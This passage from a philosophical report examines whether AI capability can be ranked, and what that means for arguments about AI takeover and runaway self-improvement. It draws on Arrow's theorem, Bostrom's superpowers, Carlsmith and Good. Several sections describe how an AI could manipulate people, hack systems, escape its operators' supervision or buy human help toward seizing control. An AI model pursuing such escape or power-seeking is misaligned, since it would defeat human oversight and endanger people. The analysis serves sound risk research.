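There is also the question of which formulas count as reasonable in the first place. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allowed for one that punishes serious incompetence, and an extreme version would score each system by its worst task. On that formula the humans get 50 and B gets 40. Admit it alongside the weighted sums, and B no longer ranks above the humans at any minimum weight. It isn't a silly formula either, because a plan that needs every step to succeed is only as good as its weakest step. (It does need comparable scores across tasks, since it has to identify which task is the worst.)

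### An impossibility theorem

Perhaps some cleverer rule could avoid weights, circles and gaps all at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that none can, at least for a problem with the same structure. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), his question was about collective decisions: which procedures can turn people's rankings of policies or candidates into one ranking for the group? D'Ambrosio and Hedden replace the people with dimensions. For capabilities, each task "votes" on the systems by ranking them, and we want an overall ranking that meets six conditions:

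- *Order only.* The result depends only on the order within each task, so rescaling a task's scores without changing their order makes no difference.
- *A full ranking.* The rule ranks every pair (ties allowed), and the ranking is transitive.
- *Any profile.* The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of scores.
- *Agreement.* If X is ahead of Y on every task, X ranks above Y.
- *Independence.* How X and Y rank against each other depends only on their own scores, not on those of some third system.
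- *No dictator.* No task is so powerful that whoever leads on it always ranks higher overall.

Each condition sounds mild. But with finitely many tasks and at least three systems, no rule satisfies all six.

The theorem doesn't make overall rankings impossible. It forces anyone who wants one to give something up, and the rules we have already met differ in what they give up:

| Condition given up | A rule this permits | B against humans |
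|---|---|---|
| Full ranking (not transitive) | Majority of tasks | B ahead |
| Full ranking (some pairs unranked) | Dominance | Unranked |
| Order only | Weighted sum | B ahead at equal weights |
| No dictator | Planning decides, other tasks break ties | Humans ahead |

D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider the agreement condition "almost incontestable" and would also keep the ban on dictators for most words. They discuss "intelligent" under the any-profile condition. We might excuse a rule for ranking people if it gives no answer about someone with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning, because such people hardly exist. We can't excuse a rule for ranking AI systems on those grounds, because lopsided profiles are the ones we want to rank. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also note that versions of the theorem hold even when the rule has to handle only a restricted range of profiles.

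They take no official position on whether every pair can be ranked, but they doubt that ordinary comparisons leave as many gaps as dominance does. For many words, they favour giving up the order-only condition. Scores then carry more information and can be combined in weighted sums, but infinitely many weightings are possible, with no reason to prefer one over another. They think the result is vagueness. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, while a long series of Suzys have somewhat worse muscles and joints but better and better hearts. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no clear point where this changes.

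On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, a comparison is determinately true only if it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions. Sen uses the same test. When the admissible weightings disagree about B and the humans, Sen's ranking leaves the pair unranked, while D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards saying that one of the two is at least as intelligent as the other, but that it is indeterminate which. This distinction matters to philosophers of language, but it makes little difference to someone trying to decide whether B is dangerous, because neither interpretation allows the claim that B is more intelligent.

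Appointing a panel of experts doesn't remove the difficulty. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, studied groups whose members each have several rankings. He proved another impossibility theorem, in which one person may dictate the result or one dimension may dominate it.

### When the scales differ in kind

Arrow's theorem assumes that we know only the order on each dimension. Hedden and Nebel describe a result by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya that allows richer measurements on some tasks but is in one way worse. It applies when the tasks fall into at least two groups with different types of scale, such as speeds in one group and mere rankings in the other, and scores can't be compared between groups. The result keeps the requirements of a full ranking, the any-profile condition, agreement and independence, and adds three more.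 Systems with equal scores on every task must rank equally, tiny changes in scores must not overturn a strict ranking, and rescaling each group in the ways its type of scale allows must not change the overall ranking.

It follows that one group of tasks alone determines the ranking, and the other tasks don't count even as tie-breakers. If speeds were the deciding group, two systems with the same speeds would have to rank equally, however much better one was at research. Hedden and Nebel find this incredible, and ask in what sense the ignored tasks could be dimensions of the concept at all.

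Hedden and Nebel examine several ways to avoid this result. Dropping the requirement about tiny changes allows some tasks to have absolute priority, so that the slightest loss on one of them outweighs any gain on a lower-priority task. That may suit a few concepts, but they think it is too extreme for most. Restricting the range of profiles also helps in some cases, but similar theorems still hold if the systems are varied enough.

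They prefer to reject the requirement about rescaling, because it confuses two different kinds of change. If every planning score triples, an examiner may have re-marked the test out of 300, or every system may have become three times as good at planning. The numbers are the same in both cases. An overall ranking should ignore the first kind of change, but there is no general reason why it should ignore the second. So they replace numbers with the quantities the numbers stand for, such as 5 kg instead of 5. A rule can then set how much a given quantity counts, and switching from kilograms to pounds doesn't affect the rule.

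This shows that sensible overall rankings are possible but doesn't identify one. Hedden and Nebel see the large number of possible rules as a virtue, since different concepts may need different rules, and they leave narrowing them down to later work. In the case of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y, there is no proof that an overall ranking of intelligence must be incoherent, but nobody has given a reason to prefer one of the many coherent rankings.

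### Which version can a risk argument use?

The weakest replacement for strict dominance is the claim that AI outperforms humans on *almost every* strategic task. This claim doesn't require weighting the tasks, and it will be true much sooner. But an army that is superior in infantry, artillery and aircraft still can't invade an island without a way to cross the water, and being superior in more types of artillery doesn't help. To show that such an AI would be dangerous, one has to explain why humans couldn't use the exceptions to stay in control. Anyone who can explain that may as well remove the exceptions from the list of tasks and claim strict dominance on the rest.

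Superiority under *every reasonable weighting* is a more serious candidate. It allows for a small deficit like B's and answers the objection that the weights are arbitrary, but it requires a common unit and a defensible set of weighting formulas. In a contest for power, the unit might be how much each advantage raises the chance of ending up in control. Nobody knows how to measure that reliably, though, and the value of skill at hacking presumably depends on how well the hacker can plan. Weighted sums also assume that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another at a fixed rate, which a defender of human control would deny. So this version can support the claim that B is more capable than humans overall, but showing that humans couldn't stop it takes a further argument.

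That leaves dominance on *the most important tasks*. It requires only ranking systems within each task, and it treats tasks unequally, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden think is permissible. It ignores every task off the list, which Hedden and Nebel found not credible in a ranking of overall ability. That isn't an objection here, because the claim is about the ability to gain and keep power, and a task that makes no difference to power isn't part of that ability.

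This is the best of the three for the danger premise, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. Because a task is either on the list or off it, and can't just be given a small weight, a borderline task can decide the whole question. If long-range planning is on the list, B fails the test by ten points. To take it off, someone would have to show that B could win and keep control while planning worse than the people opposing it.

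## Which tasks count as strategically relevant, and which humans set the mark?

Whether long-range planning counts as strategically relevant depends on which abilities would make an AI system dangerous. At least three proposals identify these abilities. All three include planning in some form, but they differ on how many of the abilities a system needs and which humans it has to outperform.

### Three proposals

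The best-known list is Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers. He chose a list because a single score would have been useless for his purpose. Suppose, he says, we somehow knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do, and it might be good at nothing except IQ tests. So he named some strategically important tasks instead. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary, sets out what each would do for an AI that wanted to take control:

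- Intelligence amplification lets it improve its own abilities.
- Strategising lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation lets it escape human control, win support and steer what people do.
- Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and is another way to escape.
- Technology research gives it military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity earns it money to spend on the takeover.

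Bostrom measures these skills against everyone else's. In strategising, manipulation and hacking, a system has to be much better than its rivals, the people it wants to influence, and the experts who defend computers, respectively. In the other three, it has to exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation by a wide margin. Two systems can't both do that in the same skill, because each would have to exceed a total that includes the other. So if two rival AI systems were equally good at technology research, and both a thousand times better than humanity, neither would have that superpower. This standard makes sense for judging whether one agent could take over the world, but humans could also lose control to two systems.

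A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but it wouldn't need them all at the start. A system that was strong at AI research could use that strength to build the social skills it lacked. B's weakness in planning might likewise be temporary. Dominance compares abilities at one moment, so it ignores what a system could learn later, unless the list of tasks includes acquiring new abilities, as Bostrom's does.

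Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. He says an AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as it can more or less fully automate the tasks.

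The word "some" makes Carlsmith's requirement much weaker than strict dominance. Strict dominance requires a system to be ahead on every strategic task, while Carlsmith requires only that it be ahead on every task in some subset that is enough to give significant power.

If the humans' scores of 50 were those of the best humans, B could have advanced capability through hacking, persuasion and research, even though it doesn't dominate the humans. Adding a task such as "running factories" to S can only make strict dominance harder to achieve, because humans might be ahead at it, and can only make advanced capability easier, because T might include it.

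Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low to cover any system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. He grants that some of the systems he covers might not be very threatening. He describes this as leaning towards a necessary condition for danger rather than a sufficient one, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. Strict dominance is closer to a sufficient condition, but a system might become dangerous well before meeting it.

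In a footnote, he also answers the complaint about a single scale. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but says that one thing can still be more intelligent than another, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. A mansion is better than a shack in almost every respect, so the example doesn't help much with a mixed profile like B's. But his definition of advanced capability never mentions intelligence, so it doesn't need the comparison.

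Ben Weinstein-Raun makes the third proposal in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks that terms such as "superintelligence" fail to single out the capabilities that would take humanity past the point of no return. He would rather watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. At present, he says, this takes at least three kinds of skill:

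- modelling and predicting the world, especially people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as things change.

Among humans, he finds these skills in world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

Weinstein-Raun stresses that strategic action, like intelligence, is not a single capability. Yet his definition lists it as a single item, without saying whether an agent must be better at all of the skills involved or only some. Suppose an agent predicts people better than any intelligence agency but is worse at building coalitions than an ordinary politician. To decide whether it is better at strategic action, we would have to weigh one skill against the other, which is the usual problem with merging tasks. Requiring the agent to be ahead on all three skills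 would avoid this problem and turn the proposal into strict dominance on a short list.

| Proposal | Tasks | How many the AI must be ahead on | Humans it must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, full superintelligence | Six superpowers | All six | Rivals and targets, or the rest of civilisation combined |
| Carlsmith, advanced capability | Tasks that give significant power | Some set | The best humans |
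| Weinstein-Raun, strategically superhuman | Real-world strategic action | One combined ability | The best groups |

Bostrom's wider definition of superintelligence, which asks for superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", falls between "all" and "some".

### Abilities that a system can buy

Weinstein-Raun uses a Rubik's Cube to show why a dangerous system needn't be good at everything. An AI that can't physically solve the cube can pay or persuade people to solve cubes for it. The same goes for driving vans, fixing pipes and much laboratory work. A task can be left out of the strategically relevant set if the system can already get others to do it.

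B scores 40 on long-range planning, but it could hire human planners who score 50. It would then tie with humans on planning and be ahead on the other three tasks, so it would dominate them, though not strictly. But people hired to plan a takeover would probably need to know what the plan was for, unlike someone hired to solve a cube, and they could warn others or refuse to go on. So a task should be removed from the list of strategically relevant tasks only if the people selling the service couldn't expose or abandon the buyer when it mattered.

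Physical labour is harder to classify. A system that depends on people to run power stations is vulnerable if they might stop, and less so once machines can replace them. Weinstein-Raun expects humans to become "more like pawns than players" even before that, and to lose the resources they need to survive once the machines exist.

Some abilities give power only as long as other people tolerate their use. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it collected a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets and go back to signing papers in person on a trading floor rather than tolerate this. If that is right, skill at trading shares matters less than it seems. Hacking is different because a hacker doesn't need the victim's permission to continue.

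### Defining "strategic" by its results

So far, this report has counted a task as strategically relevant if superior performance at it helps an agent gain or keep power. If we instead defined the strategic tasks as those that are together enough for control, the danger premise would be true by definition. The premise would then be that AI systems better than humans at everything it takes to seize control could seize control. A sceptic about the danger could dispute only whether such systems will ever exist.

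Saying that each task *helps* doesn't make the premise circular. An agent might be better at every task that helps and still fail, just as a chess player who is better at openings, tactics and endgames can lose after starting without a queen. But the weaker definition can gradually turn into the circular one. A critic says that humans would keep control because they are better at repairing power lines. The defender replies that repairing power lines must therefore be strategically relevant, and adds it to the list. If the defender does this with every counterexample, the premise can never be wrong.

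Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, finds a similar problem with describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to solve any problem. Taken literally, the description rules out every system, because some problems are provably unsolvable by any algorithm. If we restrict the problems to a set that a system could solve, "universal" means only competent within limits that we chose.

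Carlsmith also noticed the danger of circularity, so he avoided the term "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that disempowered all humans would qualify, but he was trying to forecast that kind of change, so "it's the result, not the cause". His own definition mentions power, but only "significant" power. His argument therefore needs a later premise, which could be false, that AI systems' pursuit of power would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone.

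The solution is to fix the list of tasks in advance and describe each one by what the agent does, such as finding flaws in software or talking officials into a decision. Ideas about power can guide the choice of tasks, but once the list is settled, whether superiority at those tasks would bring control is a question of fact.

A fixed list of strategic tasks also gives critics a definite claim to deny. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He pointed out that most of the growth in brain size came before humans appeared and didn't give our ancestors power close to ours. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. With a fixed list, Davis can grant that a machine would be ahead on every task and still deny that it would gain control. He couldn't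 make that objection if "strategic" meant "enough for control", because a machine ahead on every strategic task would then have control by definition.

A fixed list of tasks may omit something important because, as Carlsmith notes, the tasks that bring power change with society and technology. A list written in 1900, for example, would not have included hacking.

We may also be wrong about where power comes from today. One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion asked why we credit human dominance to general intelligence when the cause could be our skill at storing knowledge and passing it on. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for that skill, yet AI systems may prove extremely good at it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that digital systems can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn directly with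 one another.

Leaving out a task at which humans are ahead can create a false claim of strict dominance. Omitting tasks at which the machine is ahead doesn't carry this risk, because including them wouldn't change the verdict. Anyone arguing from strict dominance should therefore prefer a list that is too long to one that is too short, and accept that fewer systems will pass. For Carlsmith's condition the risk is reversed, because leaving out a task can lead us to overlook a system that deserves attention.

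### Which humans?

Majumdar argues that "human-level" doesn't refer to anything definite. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on, how to combine the results, or what resources each side may use. Even people trying to be careful are commonly vague about this. *Position* (2023), a paper that sets out levels of AGI, introduces AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", but "a human" could be almost anyone.

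A fixed list and dominance deal with part of this objection, because the list settles which tasks to compare and dominance makes it unnecessary to add up the results. We still have to specify the humans and the resources. Majumdar proposes much the same remedy. He wants every claim about AGI to name a family of tasks and a budget for computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

The median person is the lowest mark in common use. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are. Each task needs its own median, since someone with average skill at persuasion may be very bad at hacking.

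A higher mark is the best individual. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses "superintelligence" for AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This resembles dominance over the top experts, but "much" asks for a wider lead than dominance does, and "virtually all" allows exceptions. "The best humans" also sets a stricter standard than it may appear. A system strictly dominates every person p if and only if

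cᵢ(A) > maxₚ cᵢ(p) for every task i.

To outperform "the best humans" across strategic tasks, a machine must beat the best hacker at hacking and the best negotiator at negotiating, and probably nobody alive is the best at both. A machine could be incomparable with "the best humans", better at some tasks and worse at others, even if no single human could match it on more than one task.

The mark is higher still when AI is compared with groups of people. Genewein and colleagues use "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, to mean a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They count the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size, so a group never scores below its best individual. Carlsmith points out that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology,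 such as countries and companies. Groups have the greatest advantage over individuals when a task can be split up and done in parallel.

The highest mark is humanity as a whole, which Bostrom uses for three of his superpowers. Carlsmith finds it unclear what it would mean to exceed the cognitive abilities of all civilisation, and those abilities also change over time. This mark is probably too high for judging danger, because humanity has never acted as one team.

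A much lower mark may matter in practice. *Relative ability* defines some thresholds by comparing an AI with its own programmers or operators. They can do everything a "strictly infrahuman" system can, while a "par-human" system sometimes wins against them and sometimes loses. For an AI trying to escape supervision, the mark is set by the people on duty, who may be far from the best in the world, though a system that got past them would still face everyone else.

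The choice of comparison class can change the verdict completely. Take system A again, and suppose that the median adult scores 50 on every task. The other human scores are also invented:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Research | Long-range planning | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | |
| Median adult | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | A strictly dominates |
| Best individual at each task | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | A strictly dominates |
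| Best group | 88 | 78 | 85 | 75 | Incomparable |
| Best group with AI tools | 97 | 90 | 92 | 80 | The group strictly dominates |

So it can be true both that A outperforms the best humans on every strategic task and that humans outperform A on every strategic task. No human score falls from one row of the table to the next, so a system that dominates one human row also dominates every human row above it, but not necessarily those below.

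### Time, money and copies

Each score in the table also assumes a budget. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles. The average worker hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a human can solve one for about $5. o3 couldn't have made that many attempts on a budget of $5 per puzzle.

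That result is old, and Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. A comparison on a fixed budget therefore also needs to state its date.

Some definitions include cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes one that requires AGI to match every human at almost all cognitive tasks without costing more than the human would. Carlsmith, if he had to be more precise, would prefer to talk about machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. These conditions are sensible if we want to know whether AI will replace workers. They may be too strict for a struggle for power, where the relevant limit is what each side can afford, and a government would pay far more than $3,000 to break into an enemy's network.

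Time matters because an answer that arrives after the decision is worthless. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. Their ASI has to reliably outperform such groups in about a tenth of the time or less, which here means about a year at most.

How an AI model compares with a group of humans can depend on whether we count one running copy of the model or all of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario that starts with the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. Their total cognitive effort would pass that of the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about seven doublings, and that of all eight billion people after about seventeen.

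This can happen even if no single copy is better than a human expert. Extra copies help most with work that divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, and help much less when each step depends on the one before.

It is harder to decide whether to count the resources an agent already holds. A commenter under Weinstein-Raun's post imagined a small agent running on a laptop with hardly any money and without compatible goals or enforced limits, and assumed that its existence alone wouldn't mean humanity had lost. The reply was that strategic action depends on the agent's situation, so the laptop agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable groups. The commenter answered that even those groups aren't very powerful without resources, though an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

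The reply saves the definition but leaves open what resources each side should have in the comparison. If we compare them with equal resources, we measure skill, and the more skilful side may still lose in practice because the other owns nearly everything. If we compare them with the resources they actually have, a lead comes close to being power, and the definition is circular again. It seems better to include skill in the capability profile, measured under a stated resource budget, and to argue separately about who holds which resources.

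### A baseline that moves

People with better tools can do more, so any comparison with "humans" changes as technology improves. In the extreme case Genewein and colleagues describe, humans may use any technology they can invent, so they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, their report limits its imagined experts to the technology and culture of 2010.

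Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of humans. This test needs no fixed year, but it may set a much higher bar, since humans might keep adding something for a long time. Genewein and colleagues keep the 2010 version, partly because "obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed, although they would still have to direct even a very powerful system towards results they find worthwhile.

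A fixed year is useful for defining a milestone but less useful for judging danger, because people in a future conflict won't be limited to the tools of 2010. A system could qualify as ASI on this definition and still be less capable than the people of its own time, if they had good AI tools.

Another commenter objected that if AI keeps making human groups more capable, the standard for "superhuman" keeps rising, and AI might never reach it however powerful it became. Weinstein-Raun accepted that the standard would move, as it did when crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter then suggested that trying to stay ahead of AI indefinitely might be the most obvious way for humans to avoid the risk. Weinstein-Raun agreed that this was possible in principle but wasn't counting on it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. He made an exception for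 brain-computer interfaces and genetically enhanced children, which an AI can't use.

How far this answer works depends on who gets the tool and what it does. Suppose humans score 50 at planning, an AI scores 60, and a new tool adds 20 points for whoever uses it. Humans lead 70 to 60 if only they have the tool, but the AI leads 80 to 70 if both have it. More generally, a tool that turns a skill of x into a performance of φ(x), with the same strictly increasing φ for every user, leaves the order unchanged, just as rescaling a test does. A tool that replaces skill altogether can eliminate the lead, as a calculator does for long division. So a moving baseline protects humans if they can keep the best tools to themselves, or if the tools make skill matter less. Both are possible but not guaranteed, and Weinstein-Raun's reply doesn't rule them out.

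The growth and danger premises require different comparison classes. For growth, an AI has to outperform the researchers who would otherwise improve AI, equipped with the tools they have at the time. The danger premise requires it to outperform the groups that could organise against it, with whatever AI tools they can still trust. If their AI tools are copies of the system they are trying to stop, the relevant comparison may be the best human group without AI tools.

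## Does the argument for runaway growth work without a single scale?

Good (1965) stated the growth premise in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

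His definition doesn't need a scale. Like strict dominance, it takes intellectual activities one at a time, and Good's first step just picks one of them. If M is the machine, d is the task of designing machines and p is a person, then

cᵢ(M) > cᵢ(p) for every task i and every person p, so c_d(M) > c_d(p) for every person p.

Logicians call this instantiation: what is true of everything on a list is true of any one item on it.

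The step does require machine design to be on the list. Good's list contains all intellectual activities, but lists of strategic tasks are shorter. Bostrom's six superpowers include intelligence amplification, and Carlsmith's examples include research and engineering. Weinstein-Raun's three skills (predicting the world, social skills and long-range planning) don't include machine design or anything similar, so a machine could beat the best human groups at all three and still be a poor AI researcher. One list can serve both premises only if it includes machine design.

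Good also compared the machine with individuals, but a machine that is a better designer than any single engineer may still be a worse designer than the company that made it.

In another respect, growth requires less than Good's definition does. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1959, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*) asked only for a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. System B, which trails humans in long-range planning, could qualify if its research score of 90 covers AI research. So a system with a jagged profile could start the process without dominating anyone.

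### Better at what?

Good's next step goes from a better designer to "even better machines". On a single scale, it would be clear what "better" meant. With capability profiles, the new machine might be better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose system A designs a successor, which designs another, and each of them concentrates on making a better researcher:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Research | Long-range planning |
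|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| A's successor | 92 | 74 | 78 | 55 |
| The successor's successor | 94 | 68 | 84 | 48 |

Research and hacking improve with each generation, while persuasion and planning get worse, so no machine in the table dominates another. A strictly dominates the humans, who score 50 on everything, but the machine two generations later does not, because it scores below 50 on planning.

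The argument therefore needs the added premise that a system better at AI design than its own designer can produce a successor that dominates the system. The successor must also be better at AI design. If it were better only at hacking, it would be no better a designer than its predecessor, and we would have no reason to expect a further step. With this premise, we can repeat the step indefinitely, and because dominance is transitive, each machine dominates all the earlier ones.

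In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's reasoning in a way that seems to avoid the premise. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Humans designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. This works if we can rank all machines from worst to best. If we compare profiles instead, there may be no best machine that humans can build, only many that don't dominate one another. We could say that one designer is better than another only if it can build something that dominates anything the other can build. That would guarantee the next step, but the condition is demanding, and a high score in AI research wouldn't show that a machine meets it.

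Keeping the old machines helps a little. If we can give each task to whichever machine does it best, the scores for the three machines together are 94, 80, 84 and 60, which dominate A's. This requires knowing which machine to use and having enough hardware to run them all. It also won't help much with a job that needs two skills at once, such as planning a long research project. Keeping the old machines only prevents scores from falling, so the planning score stays at 60 through any number of generations unless better AI designers also produce better planners.

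### An endless chain below 120

Suppose that every new machine does strictly dominate its predecessor. Even so, the machines may not improve by much. Let the first machine score 100 on every task, and let the gains be 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, halving each time. After n generations the score is

120 − 20/2ⁿ.

There is no last machine in this chain, each strictly dominates the one before, and none ever reaches 120.

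Whether this is disappointing depends on the scale. We can replace each score x with 20/(120 − x), which is strictly increasing for scores below 120. Like any rescaling that keeps the order of scores, this leaves every verdict of dominance unchanged.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.98 |
| Rescaled score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |

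The machines are the same, but now their scores double every generation. If we know only how the machines rank, we can't tell whether progress is slowing down or accelerating.

Ordinary measurements can also differ on whether progress is slowing. Suppose successive systems get each step of a job right 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of the time. If we count correct steps, progress has almost stopped, but if we count errors, each system makes half as many as the last. In a job of 1,000 steps where any error is fatal and errors are independent, the chance of success rises from about 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 12, so counting errors is more useful for that job.

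Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, scores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 grow tenfold at each step, but their base-10 logarithms are 2, 3 and 4, which grow by a half and then by a third. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of how intelligent different systems are. That won't satisfy someone who doubts that intelligence is one quantity, so he also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence.

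### The intelligence explosion without intelligence

The version in the third section of Chalmers's paper replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G helps systems create other systems with more G, and H is a capacity we care about. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Better programmers would write programs that are even better at programming, and reasoning ability would rise along with programming ability.

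To make this precise, Chalmers assigns each system a positive number for each capacity and defines the following terms:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10% more G than another has at least 10% more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that systems with G above x have H above y. Enough G brings any amount of H, but it may take a great deal of G.
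- G′(a) is the highest value of G in any system that a can create.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to us if we can create a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from us. A system is downstream if it comes from us through a series of creators with ever higher G.

The argument's two premises are that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far above the human level. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to create them.

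1. Call ourselves AI₀. By the first premise, we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). If we have 100 and AI₁ has 110, δ is 1.1.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G′(AI₀). We created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). It follows that G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with at least 121.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so the nth system can have at least δⁿ times as much G as we do. This grows without limit.
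4. By the second premise, any level of H comes with a high enough level of G, and step 3 shows that systems can reach that level.

The growth doesn't have to continue forever. With gains of 10%, G increases a hundredfold in 49 generations and a thousandfold in 73.

The chain that never reaches 120 does not satisfy the first premise. The machine that scores 110 has 10% more G than the one that scores 100, but the best machine it can build scores 115, only about 4.5% more than the 110 its predecessor could build.

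Chalmers no longer needs general intelligence, but he still needs to measure one capacity with numbers whose ratios are meaningful. His definition of measuring a capacity requires only that the numbers put systems in the right order, though he adds that one might also want them to correspond to degrees of the capacity. His argument requires this correspondence, because otherwise 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100, 110, 115, 117.5 would be equally good measures of G for the same four systems, and his first premise would be true on the first scale and false on the second.

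The second premise requires less. To check loose tracking, we only need to know whether a system is above a given level of H, not how many times above it. H could therefore be something experts can only rank, such as the quality of research plans.

A numerical scale is also easier to find for G than for intelligence. We could count how much AI research a system completes in a month on a fixed budget, measured by how long a particular human team would take to do the same work. "Twice as much" then has a clear meaning, and we don't have to combine research with persuasion or planning in a single score.

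### Does any capacity amplify itself?

An obvious objection is that Chalmers hasn't said what G is. If a sceptic asks what will explode, the answer could be that some unspecified capacity will, and that other unspecified capacities will grow with it.

The complaint doesn't affect the logic, because the conclusion follows for any G and H that satisfy the premises. But we learn nothing about the world from this until someone names a capacity and gives evidence that it amplifies itself. Defining G as "whatever capacity amplifies itself" would be circular, just as it would be circular to define strategic tasks as those that are together enough for control. Programming ability is a proper candidate, since we can measure it without first knowing whether it will undergo runaway growth.

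Chalmers (2012) replied to commentaries on his paper, including an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would still be enormously significant. That is a good reason not to worry about a human-centred choice of H. But G needs a measure whose ratios are meaningful, and caring about a capacity doesn't give us one.

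The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that in his main argument each system must by definition exceed the previous one by at least a fixed amount δ. If δ is 10, a machine that scores 115 doesn't count as a successor to one that scores 110, so the series stops at 110. This answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether there will be a next system that counts.

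Chalmers accepts that this is the real issue. He defines the "proportionality thesis" as the claim that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and says it was mildly disappointing that no commentator focused on it. The requirement that G strictly track G′ is the same thesis applied to one capacity.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody that shows why the thesis needs evidence. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. He adds that a defender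 of Good's argument can say AI design is different in these respects. That defender may be right, but Good's reasoning alone doesn't show that AI design is different.

### Do the gains keep pace?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that the argument may not need general intelligence. He objects to its assumptions about growth, so several of his criticisms also apply to Chalmers's version with G and H.

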